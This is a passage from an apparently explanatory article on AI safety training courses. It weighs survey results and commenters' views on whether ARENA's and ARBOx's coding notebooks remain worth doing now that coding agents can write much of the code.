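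The same report gives only limited support to Lester's idea about confidence. ARENA asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained and counted 39 answers (some people gave more than one). Eighteen were about skills and knowledge, 12 about personal connections, five about confidence and four about career prospects or direction. ARBOx may be different, since it has less time to teach skills, but OAISI would have to publish its own participants' answers to show that.

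### Are the exercises the right thing to teach?

Agarwal's second complaint was about the content. The exercises in ARENA's notebooks are small and have a right answer, while researchers have to decide for themselves which experiment to run, set up the computing and judge whether a result means anything. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, Agarwal therefore suggested replacing the course with four week-long research projects, after an optional week on tools and working methods. Applicants would have to show in a quiz that they already knew the content of the notebooks.

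Several people doubted this would work. One pointed out that someone doing a notebook every other weekend would need most of a year to qualify. Another expected participants to be rusty, to spend much of each week revising, and to need TAs and carefully planned projects of 20 to 30 hours to make progress. JamesH thought the projects would probably be better for people who knew the material, but that few such people would apply, because most find it hard to get through the notebooks alone. Lester liked the idea as a next step after a course like ARENA or ARBOx.

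Agarwal was mainly thinking of ARENA's participants, many of whom could already do a solid research project. The argument is weaker for ARBOx, which has admitted people like deco, who would probably have been lost in a week of open-ended research. ARBOx2 had also partly done what Agarwal proposed by giving three of its ten days to projects.

Agarwal criticized the notebooks but still recommended ARBOx over ARENA, because ARBOx offers much of the value in 40% of the time. Agarwal also thought that people work much harder on ARENA than they would alone. Lester agreed that many ARBOx participants get more than 40% of what ARENA would give them, and added that this matters most to people short of time. Someone with five free weeks would probably learn more by spending them all at ARENA.

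Since then, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) have made the exercises harder to justify. A commenter, sturb, who had completed both ARENA and MATS, argued that agents can now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks. sturb thought that most of the valuable material would fit into a week, and that solving the exercises had not led to much better research. The most valuable things sturb took from ARENA were the confidence to pursue research, the validation of getting in, the people and the office. Lester said something similar about ARBOx, but also believes that the technical teaching works.

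It may also be getting easier to learn the material without a course. Participants in ARENA's sixth round estimated that the week on transformers and interpretability would have taken them 3.5 weeks on their own. The estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh round and 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI tutors or the eighth group's stronger academic background could explain the drop, but ARENA does not offer a reason.

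The best argument for doing the exercises by hand is that someone has to check the agent's work. If an agent builds a transformer and forgets the causal mask, the program still runs, and the training results look excellent because the model can see the tokens it is supposed to predict. A good agent would rarely make that mistake, but many other research errors also produce results that look good. People who have built the network themselves are more likely to be suspicious of such results. sturb agreed that the underlying knowledge matters, but thought people would pick it up by doing research.

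Course organisers evidently still think the notebooks are worth the time. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, a free course announced for 21 November 2026 to 6 March 2027, sets aside 14 Saturdays for them. Participants will work only on the sections most relevant to their own goals, with an instructor's help. ARENA's participants seem to want both the old material and the new. One felt that a single day of building GPT-2 had taught them months' worth of work, and lessons on working with coding agents were among the group's most frequent requests.
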